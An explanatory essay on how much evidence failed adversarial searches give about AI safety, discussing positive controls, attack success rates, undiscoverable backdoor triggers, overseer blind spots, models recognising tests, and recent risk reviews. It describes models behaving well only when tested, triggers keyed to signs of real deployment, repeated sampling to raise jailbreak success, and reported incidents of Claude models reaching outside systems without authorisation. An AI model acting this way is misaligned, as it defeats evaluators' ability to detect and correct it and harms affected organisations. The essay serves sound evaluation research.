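The usual remedy in other fields is a *positive control*, a sample that the test should flag. A developer can train a harmful behaviour into copies of a model, mix them with unaltered copies, and ask searchers to examine them all without telling them which is which. Kaur observes that laboratories routinely build models with known flaws but almost never report how often their searches find those flaws.

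Such a trial needs to be fairly large. Suppose the searchers report a failure in 18 of 20 flawed copies and in 2 of 20 unaltered ones. The best estimates are then q₁ = 0.9 and q₀ = 0.1, so an unsuccessful campaign is nine times as likely on an unaltered copy as on a flawed one. But the exact 95% intervals run from 68% to 99% for q₁ and from 1% to 32% for q₀. That ratio is about 2 at the unfavourable ends of both intervals and about 80 at the favourable ends.

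The unaltered copies may have flaws of their own, in which case some of the apparent false alarms are real discoveries. If the developer can't estimate q₀, an upper limit on it still gives a cautious value for the ratio. No equally simple correction exists for planted flaws that are easier to find than natural ones. A developer will probably plant the kinds of flaws that people have already thought of.

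Real incidents can also serve as controls. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic found three of them by scanning about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet. The AI agent it used to find these transcripts missed a set that contained the fourth case. The first scan could not have found any cases in that set, so finding none there was no evidence that none existed.

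Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts. A first stage selected 9.2 million with signs of internet access, which Claude reviewed. This scan found all four known incidents again and no others as serious. The four were not a random sample of such incidents, because all came from tests built by the same outside partner, and Anthropic knew about them when it designed the scan. Even if they had been a random sample, finding all four would show with 95% confidence only that the scan detects at least 47% of such incidents, since 0.47 to the fourth power is about 0.05. The wider scan is much better evidence than the first, mainly because it covered far more transcripts, but finding four known cases is little evidence of how well it would detect a different kind of incident.

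### Comparing attack success rates

Developers more often report an *attack success rate*, the share of harmful requests for which an attack worked, and treat a lower rate as a sign of a safer system. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that many comparisons between these rates are unsound because the rates measure different things.

Attack success rates depend partly on the number of attempts. In one study, an attack had a success rate of 89% and a rival had 31%, but the first figure came from drawing 392 responses to each request and picking the most promising, while the second came from a single response. If each attempt has a 1% chance of getting a harmful answer, 392 attempts have a 98% chance of getting at least one. In a separate experiment, asking Llama 2 7B each unaltered question 50 times, at a setting that makes its answers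 more random, succeeded at least once on 83% of the questions. The best of 17 attacks in an earlier study had reached 88% on that model, though with a different judge.

A single failed attack is almost no evidence of safety, because an attack with a 1% chance of success will usually fail on the first attempt. It would take many more failures, such as 392 in a row, to provide strong evidence that the chance is below 1%. A report that an attack failed is therefore hard to interpret unless it gives the number of attempts.

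Errors by the judge can also make one system look safer than another when it is not. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two systems both produce harmful answers half the time, and a judge is right about 80% of each system's answers. The judge flags 90% of the first system's harmful answers and 30% of its harmless ones. For the second system, the figures are 76% and 16%. The measured success rates are therefore 60% and 46%, although the true rate is 50% for both. In practice, two kinds of judge often mistook Claude 2.1's unusual way of responding safely for harm, which rarely happened with other models.

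The test requests may not be harmful either. One set that Chouldechova and colleagues examined included a request for tips on using adult dating apps. They judged that complying with only one of its ten requests about political activities would clearly break OpenAI's policy. Attacks on a model that answers such requests have a high success rate even though the model may be safe, so q₀ can be high for this reason too.

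Even with good measurements, comparing two systems takes more data than setting a limit for one. Kaur calculates that having an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the harm rate from 1% to 0.5% takes about 3,700 prompts per system. These difficulties don't affect a search meant only to produce examples of failure, because the overseer can check each example directly.

### Why an adversary misses failures

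Christiano argued in 2018 that an adversary will always miss some failures, however hard it searches. He asked readers to suppose that finding the Nth failure takes 2^N seconds. If that is the total time from the start of the search, the adversary finds 16 failures in a day, 24 in a year, and only 34 in a thousand years. Because the world is far more complex than any training procedure, a deployed system will fail in ways the search never found.

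In this example, a long period without a discovery is normal. The search finds the 24th failure after 194 days, then finds nothing for another 194 days. If failures arrived at a steady rate, a gap that long would be overwhelming evidence that they had run out. The value of an unsuccessful search as evidence therefore depends on how quickly the remaining failures become harder to find. The doubling is an illustration that Christiano did not support with measurements, but a developer can check whether the timing of past discoveries follows a similar pattern.

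### A stronger adversary, verification and transparency

Christiano proposed three kinds of remedy, and thought that all would work better with an overseer much more capable than the system under test.

The first approach is to make the adversary's job easier. Developers could give it tools for interpreting the system's internals, or count it as a success if the adversary gets the system to reason in a way that might lead to catastrophe in other circumstances. They could let it alter the system's internal computations directly, as latent adversarial training later did. They could also simplify the system's inputs so that the adversary can fake them more convincingly, or give the adversary more capable helpers.

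*Verification* is the attempt to prove that no permitted input causes bad behaviour. Proofs about large networks are extremely hard, and someone has to define bad behaviour precisely enough for a proof. Christiano suggested using a trusted model of the overseer as the definition. The model would be too slow to run every time the system acted, but the proof would only need it beforehand.

He also described a way to do without a complete definition. Checking that every input is safe would prove that the adversary must fail, but there are far too many inputs to check. The proof can be much shorter if the adversary is also allowed well-chosen "attacks" that no real input could produce, such as arbitrary activations within some range. If this stronger adversary provably fails, so does any real one. The developer then needs a catastrophe detector that also works on the artificial cases.

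*Transparency* means examining how the system reaches its decisions. Christiano thought it was more promising for malign failures than for benign ones, because a malign failure requires competence. Training develops competence only in parts of a network that affect its behaviour during training, so the parts responsible for a malign failure should be active on ordinary training cases, even if they do no harm there. An inspector might then find them without knowing which input would trigger the failure.

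He illustrated this with aliens who breed humans to solve mathematical problems. The humans have always done the work, and the aliens conclude from this behaviour that they always will. If the aliens could read the humans' minds, they might discover that the humans work only because they expect to die otherwise, and would stop as soon as they saw a chance to escape.

Christiano warned against simply training away the failures an inspection reveals, because repeated selection might remove those that people can understand and leave the rest. He thought a developer who was at all unsure of the methods should treat one visible catastrophic failure as a near miss and rethink the project.

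A reader objected to all three remedies in the comments. They argued that an adversary has to find every way the system could fail, since one failure is enough for a catastrophe, and that even if an adversary did, it would be very hard to know that it had. Verification usually assumes fast and unlimited access to the definition of bad behaviour, but consulting an overseer takes considerable time and effort. Transparency adds some safety but does not guarantee it. The argument about training cases also seemed to assume that a system cannot act intelligently in new situations.

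Christiano replied that a slower definition should only make verification take somewhat more work. The reader then suggested that a worst-case guarantee would require orders of magnitude more checks than training the system had, and that the gap would grow in complex environments. Christiano doubted this was true in general. He said that proving the property might add little work if the task itself is hard and the property is easy to satisfy, so that any given system has a close neighbour that satisfies it. The reader agreed that the problem was not always an obstacle.

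On transparency, Christiano claimed that a network's intelligence comes only from training, so its intelligent parts must do something on the training cases. He said he had not assumed that a network is intelligent only on its training data. The reader accepted this clarification.

His replies did not address the objection about adversaries, which is the most important one for interpreting an unsuccessful search. A stronger adversary raises q₁, but a developer still has to estimate q₁ for failures nobody has seen.

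### Triggers that nobody can construct

Some failures are infeasible for any adversary to find by writing inputs. For example, an agent might behave well until it reads the two prime factors of a particular 600-digit number. The agent can check the factors with one multiplication, but the tester may have no feasible way to find them. Cryptographers have proved, under standard assumptions, that a dishonest trainer can plant a trigger that no one can feasibly find by querying the model.

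An honest developer has little reason to expect that particular trigger. A more natural one would be convincing evidence that the system is in real use, such as detailed news of events from after the test. A capable system might be able to check that the news is consistent and too detailed to invent easily, while the tester can only write a poor imitation of it.

For a failure like this, q₁ is no higher than q₀, so an unsuccessful search provides no evidence that the failure is absent, whatever the search budget. A positive control with an easily written trigger would not reveal this problem, but altering activations or inspecting the network might.

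### Overseers who cannot recognise the failure

A search may also reach a failure without anyone noticing. Suppose searches reach a failure in 90% of unsafe systems and never raise a false alarm. If the overseer recognises every failure, one unsuccessful search is ten times as likely when the system is safe as when it is unsafe, and three unsuccessful searches are a thousand times as likely.

Now suppose there is a 50% chance that the overseer cannot recognise this kind of failure at all, perhaps because it involves invented citations that nobody looks up. The probability that n campaigns all report nothing for an unsafe system is then

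0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1^n

One unsuccessful campaign gives a likelihood ratio of 1.8 to one in favour of safety. Further unsuccessful campaigns cannot raise it above two to one, because they share an overseer and so are not independent. In general, if the chance of a shared blind spot is b, the likelihood ratio cannot exceed 1/b. More searching therefore soon stops helping, but a different overseer who might see what the first one missed could help a great deal.

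An automatic judge is convenient for large searches but may have such a blind spot. That could partly explain why Llama 405B confirmed far fewer of Bukharin and colleagues' attacks than human judges did.

### Systems that notice the test

The limit of 1/b also applies if b is the chance that an unsafe system recognises every test and behaves well throughout. A tester who puts this chance at 20% can never get more than five-to-one evidence of safety from behavioural tests, whether random or adversarial. Kaur makes the same point in terms of information. If a model adopts one strategy whenever it infers that it is being tested, every result depends on that strategy, and combining many tests can't reveal more about the model than the strategy does.

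Models probably notice they are being tested more often under adversarial search than under random sampling, because adversarial cases are unusual by design. Retraining can increase this risk by teaching the model what attacks look like. Positive controls may also mislead, since searchers can catch a planted flaw in a model that does not notice the test and still miss the same flaw in one that does. The measured q₁, the probability that a search finds a flaw that is present, is then too high, and the tester will give an unsuccessful search too much weight.

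Searching records of real use avoids part of the difficulty, because the system had no test to recognise. But the records cover only situations that have already arisen, so the search can find a catastrophic failure only after it has caused harm. A system may also be wrong about which situations are tests. In the four incidents that Anthropic investigated, the instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a set-up mistake had connected Claude to the real internet.

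### How evaluators weigh the evidence

METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates advanced AI systems, had to judge how much weight to give an unsuccessful search when it reviewed Anthropic's assessment of the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 might carry out sabotage (METR, 2026). In March it agreed that the risk was very low, although it found several of the supporting claims weak. Its confidence rested partly on the model having already spent weeks in public use without a major incident. Those weeks were a large sample of ordinary use, so they are good evidence against common failures but much weaker evidence against a failure that needs a rare trigger.

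Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers later models and argues that undetected severe misalignment that broadly affects a model's behaviour is very unlikely. Its four supporting arguments draw on experience with earlier models, experience with training processes designed to be adversarial, the training of the current models, and an assessment of their alignment. The report rates such misalignment as only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely" on each argument alone.

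Several weak arguments can make a strong one if their errors are independent. Four arguments that each multiply the odds of a conclusion by three would then together multiply them by 81. The total would be lower if some of the arguments relied on similar tests that a model could recognise. Anthropic acknowledges that models may notice evaluations more often than it believes, and that misalignment which appears only in certain contexts may be more harmful and harder to find than it expects.

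In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's view in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was indeed low as of July, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk.

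In Kaur's terms, that last judgement means q₁ might be low, in which case a reassuring result should hardly change anyone's mind. Jurkovic and colleagues could agree with Anthropic's conclusion because they had a separate reason for it. That reason will weaken as models improve. It also depends partly on another search, because the claim that a model lacks a dangerous ability rests on failed attempts to bring the ability out. Anthropic lists hidden capabilities among the possible errors in its report.

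The review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Examples missing from the public version led the reviewers to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review, but it made no redactions and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) thinks evaluators would not yet gain much by checking companies' claims, because the claims are too imprecise to verify or disprove. Cotra, who works at METR but was giving a personal view, points out that there is no settled way to measure whether an AI system might try to undermine human control. When a model does well on an alignment benchmark, outsiders often can't tell whether training has only taught it to game the benchmark. Cotra therefore wants evaluators to publish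 as much of their evidence as possible so that other scientists can judge it. Companies currently publish too little for that. In nine public documents about leading models, Kaur found only one measurement of harm that gave the exact numbers of both failures and trials.
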